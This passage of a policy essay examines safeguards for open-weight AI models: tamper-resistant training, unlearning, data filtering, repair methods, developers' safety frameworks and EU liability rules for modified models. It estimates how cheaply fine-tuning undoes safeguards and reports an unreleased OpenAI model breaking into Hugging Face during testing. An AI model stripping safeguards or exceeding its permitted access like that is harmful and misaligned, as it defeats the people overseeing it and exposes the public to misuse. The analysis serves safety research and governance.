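L is the model's error on a set of tasks, θ is its weights, and λ sets how much resistance counts compared with ordinary performance. Because of the minus sign, the total falls when the simulated attacker's model makes more errors. The model resists poorly if λ is too small, and its ordinary performance suffers if λ is too large.

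Unlearning tries to remove a dangerous ability from a model. Its simplest form uses the same formula with k set to zero, which trains the model to do worse at harmful tasks without accounting for later retraining. Circuit breaking works on the model's internal activity instead of its errors. It scrambles that activity when the model processes harmful text and tries to leave it unchanged for other text.

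Papers that propose such defenses often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of retraining examples. Results are worse when other researchers do the testing. Casper and colleagues report that outside tests have consistently undone leading methods within dozens of steps, including methods designed specifically to resist tampering. The best result they know of from an outside test is several hundred steps. Defenses that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and its ability to write fluently. O'Brien and colleagues left one well-known method, TAR, out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate to run. Earlier tests had found that it resisted retraining poorly and harmed the model's writing.

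One reason for these failures is that each method trains the model against a narrow range of simulated attacks. An outsider who uses different data or settings is then using an attack the model wasn't trained to resist. A defense's designers also have less incentive than a rival to look for the settings that break it.

Unlearning may also hide knowledge without removing it. Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. O'Brien and colleagues quote this finding, and their comparison of filtering and circuit breaking supports it.

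| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on biology text | lasted longest | failed much sooner |
| Retraining on encyclopedia articles | no change | failed quickly |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | failed | held |
| Retraining and answer supplied | failed | failed |

The encyclopedia articles are the most telling case because they were not about dangerous biology, so the models can hardly have learned much of it from them. If the knowledge came back anyway, it must already have been in the weights. The filtered models had no such knowledge to recover, so they did not change.

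The two methods partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Models with both resisted questions even when the answer was supplied, and they generally withstood retraining at least as well as models with filtering alone. But no safeguard tested withstood retraining combined with supplied information, and an attacker could realistically use both.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information. They had Claude rewrite the biology documents with errors and added these versions to the last phase of training. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

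Casper and colleagues suggest running tamper-resistant training for much longer, or during pretraining, and simulating a wider variety of attacks. They also say it may be impossible to deeply remove some kinds of knowledge after pretraining. The evidence so far fits either view, but a developer deciding today whether to publish a dangerous model shouldn't count on these methods to make it safe.

### Releasing only part of a model

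A developer can also use a split deployment, in which users run some of the model's layers on their own machines and the developer's server runs the others. Because users can't run the whole model by themselves, the developer can watch for misuse and cut off access. But the two sides have to exchange data for every token, which makes the model slower, and outsiders might reconstruct the missing layers. Casper and colleagues report that researchers do not yet understand how the difficulty of reconstructing them depends on the size of the model or of the hidden part.

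Other proposals would tie a model to particular secure chips or publish its weights in encrypted form. Secure chips are specialized hardware that many users lack, and encryption so far works in practice only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading open models. None of these proposals is an open-weight release in the usual sense. They could give a developer a trial period before publishing the full weights, but they offer no protection once the full weights are published.

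### Repairing derivatives

Other methods restore a model's safeguards after fine-tuning. One is Han and Takahashi's correction, described earlier, which is a small add-on that users can attach to any derivative of the same original model and later remove.

Han and Takahashi scored models on harmful requests, hacking requests, unnecessary refusals and general ability. On average across the four measures, the correction recovered about 55% of the losses in the Llama derivatives and about 36% in the Qwen derivatives. It mostly improved safety and did little to restore general ability.

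SafetyLock adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs. Its developers reported that it cut harmful responses from about 60% to under 1% in models fine-tuned on toxic data. Antidote removes selected weights, and another method briefly retrains the model on a single safety example. SafeLoRA and Lisa limit the damage earlier, during fine-tuning. Han and Takahashi note that the published tests of SafetyLock used models its developers had fine-tuned themselves. An organization that downloads a stranger's model usually doesn't know how it was trained, so a repair may work less well on that model than it did in the laboratory.

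Repairs like these could still prevent a lot of accidental harm. Tse and colleagues point out that a large share of applications may depend on a few open models, so the same flaw could appear in many products at once. One correction for each original model could then help many businesses that have neither the money nor the expertise to repeat the safety training.

These corrections do almost nothing against deliberate misuse, because someone who wants a model without refusals can leave the correction off or detach it. Han and Takahashi do not claim that their correction can withstand an attacker who knows about it, and they warn that publishing such corrections could help people who want to weaken safeguards.

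### Measuring how long a safeguard lasts

Researchers measure tamper resistance in several ways, including training steps, tokens, computing power and effort, which makes their results hard to compare. A step can include any number of training examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps use 4,800 examples, so a defense that fails after several hundred steps may have faced as much retraining as one that withstands thousands of examples.

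The cost to an attacker is a more useful measure. If T is the level of dangerous ability that matters, the durability of a safeguard is:

durability = the lowest cost of any change to the model that brings its dangerous ability up to T

Testers can try only some of the possible modifications to a model, so a safeguard that survives every test might still fail against an untried one. A single successful modification can refute a claim of durability, and the effort it required is an upper limit on how durable the safeguard is, because an easier method may exist. Continued searches for easier methods by independent testers are more informative than many similar tests by the people who designed the safeguard.

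Tests of these safeguards should cover more than fine-tuning. People routinely compress, merge and distill open models, and any of these changes might weaken a safeguard even when nobody intends it. Casper and colleagues found that researchers had not yet tested tamper-resistant methods against these changes, and that no existing set of tests covered the full range.

Removing a safeguard mainly takes computing power, data and skill. Computing power is probably the smallest obstacle. The longest retraining in *Deep Ignorance* took about 34 chip-hours for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Retraining a model with 32 billion active parameters on the same number of tokens would take roughly 160 chip-hours, or about $500. Even if a safeguard withstood ten times as much retraining, reaching that limit would cost only about $5,000, which a small criminal group could afford.

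Data may be a bigger obstacle, although Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much difference it makes. *Deep Ignorance* used a ready-made collection of relevant documents in its tests. Anyone else would have to find and select the material, and some practical laboratory knowledge may not be written down. Data is probably a smaller obstacle in hacking, where a model can practice on exercises that a computer scores.

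The cost of skill is harder to estimate. One skilled person can supply an altered model to everyone else, so developers should estimate the cost for the most capable person likely to publish one, rather than for a typical user.

A test should also measure how well the altered model still works. If retraining brings back knowledge of dangerous biology but leaves the model unable to reason or write clearly, the safeguard has partly succeeded. The developer needs the same measurements for the protected model before anyone alters it, because users will avoid a safe model that is noticeably worse than its rivals.

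A filter that would cost $50,000 to undo adds little protection if an equally capable unfiltered model is free to download. Filters are most useful in the strongest open models, and more useful if other developers also use them. The Singapore Consensus accordingly lists shared filters for weapons-related training data among its research priorities.

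## What developers' safety frameworks say about changes after release

Any safeguard built into a model's weights may not last, so it matters whether developers keep checking the model after release. Their safety frameworks set out when they promise to do this. The frameworks cover a developer's own updates fairly well, but they address outsiders' changes mostly before release and do little to constrain rivals' models.

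The table compares three frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) applies to a company that does not release its model weights. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to a company that sells closed models but has also published the weights of gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues wrote the third framework (published November 2026) specifically for open-weight models.

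| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Tse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a new assessment? | A date every 3 to 6 months, or a significantly more capable model | A new or updated release that could plausibly reach a threshold | A material change in training, design, tools or form of release |
| Do fine-tuning access and publishing weights count? | No separate trigger | Yes, if earlier assessments no longer fit | Yes, as a change in the form of release |
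| Does the developer retest older models as tools improve? | Reports cover all models still on offer, but new tests are optional | No fixed schedule | Yes, when the developer changes the tools |
| Do outsiders' changes count? | Mainly as a result of stolen weights | Mainly before the company publishes weights | Yes, through worst-case tests before release and monitoring afterwards |
| What if a released model turns out to be dangerous? | Company leaders decide, and can withdraw it | The company can withdraw a hosted model, but has no set steps for public weights | Platforms, users and defenders have to respond |

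All three frameworks require a model to be reassessed when the developer takes certain actions or when a set date arrives. They don't require the developer to run new tests if an outsider publishes an altered version that is much better at hacking.

### Anthropic's policy since 2023

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy required stronger protection for a model if it already had a dangerous ability, or if someone could add that ability for less than 1% of the cost of the model's original training. Ways of adding it included fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and scaffolding.

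That was a generous allowance. The example model in the section on fine-tuning took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain, so the allowance in computing power would be:

0.01 × 2.9 × 10²⁴ = 2.9 × 10²² operations

This is about 3,000 times the fine-tuning job in the same example. It would take a hundred data-center chips a little over eight days and cost roughly $60,000 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. The longest retraining in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, so a run 18 times as long would have fit within 1%.

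Anthropic also required tests to leave a buffer below a threshold, large enough for a sixfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. For example, tripling both computing power and the efficiency of the methods raises effective compute ninefold.

Anthropic dropped both numbers in version 2, released in October 2024. Its tests now had to match the effort it expected from potential attackers, and it would informally estimate how much later progress might add. It argued that the science of testing could not yet support a precise buffer. Matching the attacker is arguably the better principle, because an attacker's budget has no fixed relation to the cost of the original training. But outsiders could no longer check what Anthropic did against a number.

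Version 2 also changed the schedule for full assessments. Anthropic would carry one out after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements made since pretraining. The second trigger matters more for released models because it covered better methods as well as larger training runs. The interval had previously been three months, which Anthropic said had led its teams to prioritize the frequency of tests over their quality.

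Anthropic (2026) admitted on its policy's history page that it had broken some of its own rules in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, and it had not designed the tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The delay hardly matters, but the missing techniques are more serious because anyone who obtained the weights could use them. A developer that tests without them may underestimate what an altered copy can do.

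In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) again. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research group GovAI, the first version had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Version 3 drops that general commitment, separates what Anthropic promises to do by itself from what it recommends for the industry, and introduces Risk Reports.

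Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model the company offers publicly on a chosen date within the 30 days before publication, and some models it uses only internally. For each model, the report must give test results, describe the safeguards and assess the remaining risk. This is an improvement for older models, because those still on offer are reviewed at least twice a year even if nobody has changed them.

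The review may be brief, though. Anthropic can discuss similar models together, and the policy doesn't require new test results. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the chapter on misaligned AI is more than 60 pages long, but only about one page covers models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2. That may be enough for misalignment, since an argument that the strongest models are safe will often apply to weaker ones too. It is less reassuring for misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon might prefer an older model if its filters are weaker.

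The reports also stop covering a model when Anthropic stops offering it, even though a copy stolen before then would still work.

Between Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. The system card that accompanies most new models counts as a public analysis. A series of moderate updates, each with its own system card, might therefore never trigger a separate analysis, although the next Risk Report would cover the resulting model within six months.

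Anthropic has also become less specific about what it would do if a released model proved too dangerous. Under version 2 of its framework, it would replace a model it could not protect with a safer one and, in the worst case, delete the weights. Under version 3, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the safeguards are adequate and what to do about releases. They can still withdraw a model, which would work quickly for a closed model. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2.

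### What counts as a change at OpenAI

OpenAI's framework is the clearest of the three about fine-tuning access and weights. It covers any new or updated release that might plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI has not dealt with. One of its examples is a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it or giving them the weights. Another is a small update or distilled model that is unexpectedly capable.

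This clause addresses much of the criticism that companies look only at new models. A year-old model with unchanged weights needs a new assessment if OpenAI decides to publish it. But the duty applies only if OpenAI judges that the change makes the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applicable.

The framework has two thresholds in each field it tracks. Before releasing a model that reaches the lower one, High, OpenAI needs strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, as well as security controls while it develops the model. It is hard to see how a company could protect weights from theft and also give them to everyone, so in practice OpenAI could hardly publish the weights of a model that reaches High unless it found safeguards that survive modification. This is why it mattered so much whether the altered gpt-oss reached High in OpenAI's worst-case test.

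The framework also sets a fixed baseline for biology. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, so open-weight models released since then can't make a new model look less dangerous on this measure. The fixed baseline avoids the problem of many small increases that each look acceptable.

The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a model at High without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed. It must also judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. A rival's open release could therefore weaken the protections around OpenAI's closed models, although these conditions limit how far.

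Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that OpenAI's new framework no longer required the company to run safety tests on fine-tuned versions of its models (Fortune, 2025). He called this "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that OpenAI had updated the document. In the framework's first version, from December 2023, OpenAI had said it would train versions of its models for particular kinds of misuse, without safeguards, to find the worst case.

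OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss four months after Adler's complaint, so it had not given up the practice for open-weight models. His complaint applies more strongly to closed models, which customers may be able to fine-tune and thieves might steal. A developer that has tested only the ordinary version will not know what either group could produce.

### OpenAI's revision in 2026

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two developments that had highlighted the growing risks. One OpenAI model had been involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that another, Astra, might have reached Critical, the higher threshold for cybersecurity.

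The model that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased one that OpenAI was still testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI has since required a new form of monitoring during the reinforcement learning of its most capable models. The monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds about 20% to the computing power needed.

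The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI did pause work on Astra. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical, the first the company had put at that level, and described the stronger safeguards it would need for release. Given the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

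OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on September 28. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, organizes the company's safeguards into three stages: research, internal use and external release. The main measures, such as isolating models during research and monitoring them in use, depend on OpenAI's control of the computers. They are a sensible response to a model that escaped during testing, but they do nothing about copies of gpt-oss and would not help if another company published weights with Astra's abilities.

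### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind started with numerical triggers, as Anthropic did. In its first framework, in May 2024, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. By September 2025 it had dropped these intervals. Instead, it would assess a new frontier model before its first outside release, and a later version if it judged that the version had meaningful new abilities or performed materially better.

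There are good reasons to give up fixed intervals. A small amount of extra training can improve a model a great deal, while a large increase in compute might add little to the abilities that matter. But outsiders can't easily tell when a company has missed a trigger based on judgment, because nobody can say on which day an improvement became "material". Anthropic could admit to being three days late because its policy specified a number of months.

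Meta has published the weights of many of its models, so it has relied more on its thresholds. In its 2025 framework, it promised not to release a model it rated as high risk, and to stop developing one it rated as critical. It defined a critical model as one that would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome. The word "uniquely" makes the rating depend on marginal risk, because once a rival has published a similar model, the next one no longer enables the outcome uniquely.

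OpenAI says Meta's framework informed OpenAI's criteria for which dangers to track. One criterion is that the harm must have been impossible with the tools of 2021. That baseline is fixed, whereas Meta's baseline of existing models rises with every release.

Developers of open models also know little about what happens to their models after release. Tse and colleagues, citing a later Meta document, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, say that developers themselves acknowledge that methods for monitoring open-weight models are poor.

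### Why open weights need lower thresholds

Tse and colleagues adapt a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, mainly for developers that keep control of their models. The framework uses "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings. Tse and colleagues examine each stage of the framework to find which protections would stop working once the weights were public. Their version applies only to open models at or near the frontier in a dangerous field, which excludes most open models.

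Their central recommendation is that an open model should cross a threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They give no formula, but a simple one captures the reasoning:

remaining risk = risk without safeguards × share of misuse that safeguards fail to stop

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer will accept a remaining risk of 10 on some scale. If filters and account bans stop 90% of the serious misuse of a closed model, the developer can release one that would score 100 without them. If nothing reliably stops misuse of downloaded weights, an open model can score no higher than 10. This is why a developer releasing open models can't simply copy a closed company's threshold.

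Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the argument depends on closed models' safeguards working well. A closed model whose filters anyone can get past should also have a low threshold. They add that thresholds for open models could rise over time if the people using those models become good at finding threats and building defenses.

A developer considers four things when deciding where to set a threshold. The first is the deployment environment, meaning where people will run the model and under what oversight. People in any country could run an open model, in settings ranging from a hobby project to a hospital.

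The threat source comes next, and it includes accidents and faults in the model as well as people who mean harm. Tse and colleagues divide these people into four groups by skill and money. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, professional teams can retrain it fully, and well-resourced actors have computing power and private data comparable to those of the model's original developer. They stress that these groups interact, since a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users.

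The third consideration, enabling capability, is what the model makes possible. For an open model, this means the most a well-resourced actor could get it to do through fine-tuning, regardless of what the released version does. The last is societal resilience, or how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. Mandatory screening of DNA orders and better network security would both increase resilience.

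A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. Tse and colleagues call for an overall judgment and provide no scores, so two developers could apply the method to the same model and disagree. Under this method, a model that is too dangerous today might be acceptable later, after defenses improve.

Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but people in every society can download public weights at the same time. A country with good DNA screening and well-maintained networks might absorb a release that would do serious damage elsewhere. The framework does not specify which society's resilience a developer should use.

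### Green, yellow and red

The result of the assessment puts a model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, including for versions that others alter | Publishes the weights, with documentation and monitoring of their effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable with extra measures by the developer and the platforms that host the model | Restricts access or widens it in stages |
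| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release |

The condition for green is demanding because the risk must be broadly acceptable both for the published model and for versions that others have stripped of refusals or trained for harm. Few frameworks make developers responsible in advance for what others do to their models.

Open models differ most from closed ones in the yellow category, because a developer can't rely on filters and monitoring once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues therefore suggest that the developer of a yellow model give selected researchers access, approve individual downloads, or run the model as a hosted service while it decides whether to release the weights.

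The paper cites GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai held back for two weeks, as an example of a staged release. It does not place the model in a zone, although that would have been the most useful test of its method. To meet the green condition, Z.ai would have to argue that the risk from versions now circulating with their safeguards removed is broadly acceptable. That would be hard to argue for a tool that can attack an up-to-date browser for about $1,000.

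How much testing a model needs depends on how capable it is compared with closed models. A model that exceeds them should get the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that equals them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only lighter measures. This saves small developers from needless work. But the same ability requires less testing as closed models improve, so one that called for an audit this year may need only a simplified evaluation next year. Tse and colleagues recognize that small increases can accumulate and recommend periodically reviewing whether the threshold for release should change, but they don't specify a date or size of increase that would trigger a review.

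The frameworks say a developer should retest the affected parts of a model after material changes in its training data, later training methods, design, tools, agent abilities or form of release. The jump in hacking ability from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 shows why the list includes later training.

### When a published model turns red

A developer may find out only after release that a model belonged in the red zone. For instance, a new training method might make altered copies far more dangerous, or an attack might reveal an ability that the tests missed. The framework states that the release can't be reversed and that the response has to come from the wider ecosystem.

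Tse and colleagues describe several measures that could help monitor and respond to what people do with a model after its release. Platforms that host models could check the identity of people who download them and monitor use on their own servers. The developer could track published modified versions, and look at misuse of similar closed models for clues about what people are doing with private copies. Fingerprints in the weights could help trace where a version came from. Companies could also share warnings and coordinate their response to incidents.

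Some of these measures would help. If an open model became able to exploit a certain type of software flaw, an early warning could let companies fix their systems before many attackers found out. A warning about a biological danger could speed up the screening of DNA orders, though probably not by enough to matter within weeks. None of the measures would disable a copy of the model on somebody's own machine.

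The developer could still stop offering the model on its own service, replace the official download with a safer version, and use what it had learned to set the threshold for its next release. These steps would reduce casual use, but the people most likely to cause serious harm would be the least likely to give up their copies.

The document contains recommendations but no promise that Z.ai will follow them. It sets no deadline for responding to a reclassified model and doesn't identify who would have to pay. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question. The framework is more realistic about released weights than its Western counterparts, but it is a weaker commitment. Anthropic at least has a publication schedule, so readers can check whether it publishes on time.

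### Do the frameworks ignore released models?

Safety frameworks generally cover developers' own updates to models already in use, as well as new models. Anthropic reviews every model it still offers, OpenAI's framework covers new features and changes in access, and Google DeepMind re-examines later versions that are materially better. The weakness is that companies decide for themselves which changes are significant.

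This criticism is stronger for changes made by outsiders. Developers try to anticipate these changes before a release by testing what an attacker could do with the weights, but they have no duty to check afterwards whether they were right. Anthropic's trigger of six months of accumulated improvements came closest to such a duty, but Anthropic publishes no weights. A developer of open models could adopt the same rule and repeat its worst-case test on its strongest released model every six months. It also has the weights, so it could do this without anyone's permission.

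The frameworks also leave out most of the harm that people are known to have caused with altered open models. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The April version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other problems to the company's usage policy. Ordinary fraud and synthetic images of child abuse fall below these thresholds. The developer of a closed model can still respond to them by banning accounts, but bans don't stop people from using a model whose weights are public.

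### How the frameworks treat rivals' models

A company's safety framework cannot bind its competitors, but it can determine how the company responds to them. Usually, a competitor's dangerous release gives the company an argument for relaxing its own rules.

If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because other companies' models pose similar risks, it has to explain what it knows about those models, how the comparison affected its decision and what benefits it expects. It also has to report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk.

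Anthropic has also made two promises about models that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and both depend on what its competitors do. If Anthropic clearly has the lead, it will delay such a model until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors can make a similarly strong argument, it will at least match their protections. If one competitor published the weights of such a model, the second condition would probably no longer be met, because that competitor could hardly argue that the risk was contained. Anthropic could still choose to delay its own model, but the second promise would no longer require it to.

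The frameworks barely address distillation, which falls between misuse and competition. In 2024 Anthropic removed protection against distillation from the security standard for its less dangerous models, saying that none of them had reached a harmful threshold but that distillation remained a concern for more capable models. That was reasonable if the only worry was the immediate transfer of a dangerous ability. But the campaigns of 2026 mainly collected coding and agent skills, which a rival could build on. A framework that covers only the current danger of each model leaves out what that model could contribute to another developer's later models.

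### Whether thresholds already allow for theft and modification

Defenders of the frameworks can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that a developer can set its threshold for the model without safeguards. The developer removes the refusals, trains the model to do harmful tasks, and uses the results to decide what protection the model needs. If someone later steals the weights and removes the safeguards, they get only capabilities the developer has already measured. On this view, a separate rule for modified models would be redundant.

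The reply holds when the developer's test is at least as good as the attack. Anthropic's 1% allowance and its later requirement to match the efforts of potential attackers were meant to ensure this. The reply fails if the developer tests only a model that still refuses harmful requests, or leaves out ordinary techniques, as Anthropic admitted doing in its first year.

The test also has to stay valid for as long as the weights exist. A developer may retire a closed model after only a year or two and lock up or delete the weights, but it cannot withdraw weights it has made public. After about two months of further training by Z.ai, GLM-5.3 scored about two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2 in the Japanese hacking test. Outsiders might not have matched that, but a margin of 50% or even 100% in the threshold for GLM-5.2 would have been too small to cover the improvement its own developer made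 by August.

When a model reaches a threshold, the developer's safeguards also have to suit the way the model is released. A threshold that accounts for modification achieves little if the developer then publishes the weights and relies on refusals that anyone can remove.

In May 2025 Anthropic changed one of its security standards so that it no longer had to protect against theft by some insiders. Anthropic explained in its changelog that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people having a model without safeguards, which it thought more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through stolen weights. This assumes that a thief would keep the weights or share them with few people. If the thief posted them on a public site, as someone did with LLaMA's weights in 2023, large numbers of people would have the model without safeguards.

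Anthropic's April 2026 policy goes further in its recommendations for the whole industry. It says that developers of models that could help expert teams make new biological weapons should show that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with "stolen or modified model weights". Meeting that standard would probably require security strong enough to resist very capable attackers. Anthropic does not promise to meet it regardless of what its competitors do. A company that published the weights of such a model could meet the standard only if it had a safeguard that well-resourced attackers could not undo.

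## Who is legally responsible for a modified model

A safety framework is a company's promise about its own conduct, so it can't bind a stranger who alters the company's published model, but a law could. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, someone fine-tunes away the refusals, a website hosts the altered copy, and a criminal uses it in an attack. Lawmakers could impose duties on any of the four. The company has the money and expertise to manage the risk, but it doesn't control the altered copy. The person who modified the model made the decisive change, but may be impossible to identify. The website can delete only its own copy, and the criminal is already breaking the law.

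So far, lawmakers have given most of the duties to the original developer.

### Arguments for regulating developers or modifiers

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, weigh these choices for the EU and the UK. They call the company that built the model the upstream developer and anyone who modifies it a downstream developer.

If the law puts duties directly on modifiers, a regulator can act against the person who made a model dangerous without relying on the original developer to do so. Honest businesses would also know what the law requires of them, and regulators could see who is changing which models even if the only duty were to register. But there are many modifiers. The number of organizations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows customers to modify models, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Compliance costs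 fall hardest on small firms, and some would ignore the rules if they thought enforcement unlikely. A modifier may also know too little about the original model to judge how a change has affected it.

Original developers are fewer and richer than those who modify their models, and many already take some of the relevant precautions, such as screening customers or leaving a margin in their safety tests. But they can't predict every modification, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of the duties they considered would be impractical for open models. Strict duties might also lead developers to forbid modification. A company could also evade a ban on training with certain data by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning.

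Governments could also rely on voluntary guidance and tort law instead of passing new rules. Tort law, which lets people sue those whose carelessness harmed them, can deal with dangers that nobody foresaw. It also places little burden on careful modifiers because it applies only after harm has occurred. However, a victim would have to prove that a developer's carelessness caused the harm, with far less information than the developer has. Lawsuits also deter only people who have something to lose, and an individual who removes a model's safeguards at home could not pay for a billion dollars of damage from an attack.

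Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and requiring original developers to consider likely modifications in any legally required assessment of their models. They would add duties for modifiers only if harm continued despite those measures. Under their proposed test, a modifier would have duties only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either significantly altered its safeguards, intentionally or knowingly, or had some other reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. The modifier would then have to register with the authorities and show that the risk was still acceptable or that new measures controlled it.

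This legal test would cover someone who deliberately removes a regulated model's safeguards for a few cents, but usually not a travel company that accidentally weakened a model's refusals. Because the test partly depends on what the modifier knows, a company that never checks its fine-tuned model could truthfully say that it did not know about the damage. Requiring a basic safety test before a modified model is sold would remove that excuse, but would add some expense for small businesses.

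### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that the Act does not settle who must comply after somebody else modifies the model. The European Commission (2025) therefore issued guidelines. A modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, its capabilities or its systemic risk, which is the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. As an indication of when this happens, the Commission uses training compute:

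compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

If a modifier can't be expected to know how much compute the original developer used, and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of one of its general thresholds.

| Original model | Threshold if its compute is unknown |
|---|---|
| Has systemic risk | ⅓ × 10²⁵ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Any other general-purpose model | ⅓ × 10²³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²² operations |

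A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it, not the whole model. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the full duties to assess and reduce that risk.

The Commission chose a relative threshold so that the rule would treat large and small models alike, since fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more compute. It also reasoned that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, and the EU's rules largely leave that provider responsible for them.

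### A small fine-tuning run under the rule

The example model in the section on fine-tuning took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain, and fine-tuning it on 50 million tokens took about 9.6 × 10¹⁸. The threshold is therefore:

⅓ × 2.9 × 10²⁴ ≈ 9.6 × 10²³ operations

The modifier would become a provider only if the fine-tuning were 100,000 times as large, which would mean training on 5 trillion tokens. If the modifier could not find out or estimate the compute used to train the original model, the lower fallback threshold would apply, but the fine-tuning would still be about 3,500 times too small.

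Removing refusals or merging two models takes even less compute. Improving a model's abilities can also take little compute. According to Williams and colleagues, most of the methods that Davidson and others studied raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. They also report that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A modifier could therefore improve a model substantially and stay far below the one-third threshold.

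The European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might meet the criterion at that time, and called the rule primarily forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a benefit because most businesses can adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. That is a good reason to exempt a bakery's chatbot, but not to exempt someone who publishes a leading model with its safeguards removed.

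A regulator might still be able to argue that such a person is a provider. The one-third threshold is only indicative, and CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by another law firm, treats a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk as the core test. Removing the refusals of a model that can build cyberattacks could plausibly change its systemic risk significantly. However, the Commission's FAQ describes the one-third rule as if it were the whole test. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

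The same training has different legal effects depending on who does it. When a provider develops its own model further, including by distilling, compressing or merging it, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the provider's duties continue throughout that model's life. Under this approach, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai produced by training GLM-5.2 further, would count as the same model. If an unrelated company had done the same training on the public weights, it would have become a provider only if the change was large enough. For fine-tuning through an API, the Commission suggests that control of the weights may help decide who counts as the modifier.

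A company that trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model isn't modifying the rival's weights, so the one-third rule does not obviously apply. Like any other developer, the company is the provider of its own model, and its duties depend on that model's compute and capabilities. The rival does not become responsible for the new model.

### What the original developer still owes

The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from keeping technical documentation for regulators, preparing information for companies that build on the model and, if they are outside the EU, appointing a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also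 designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

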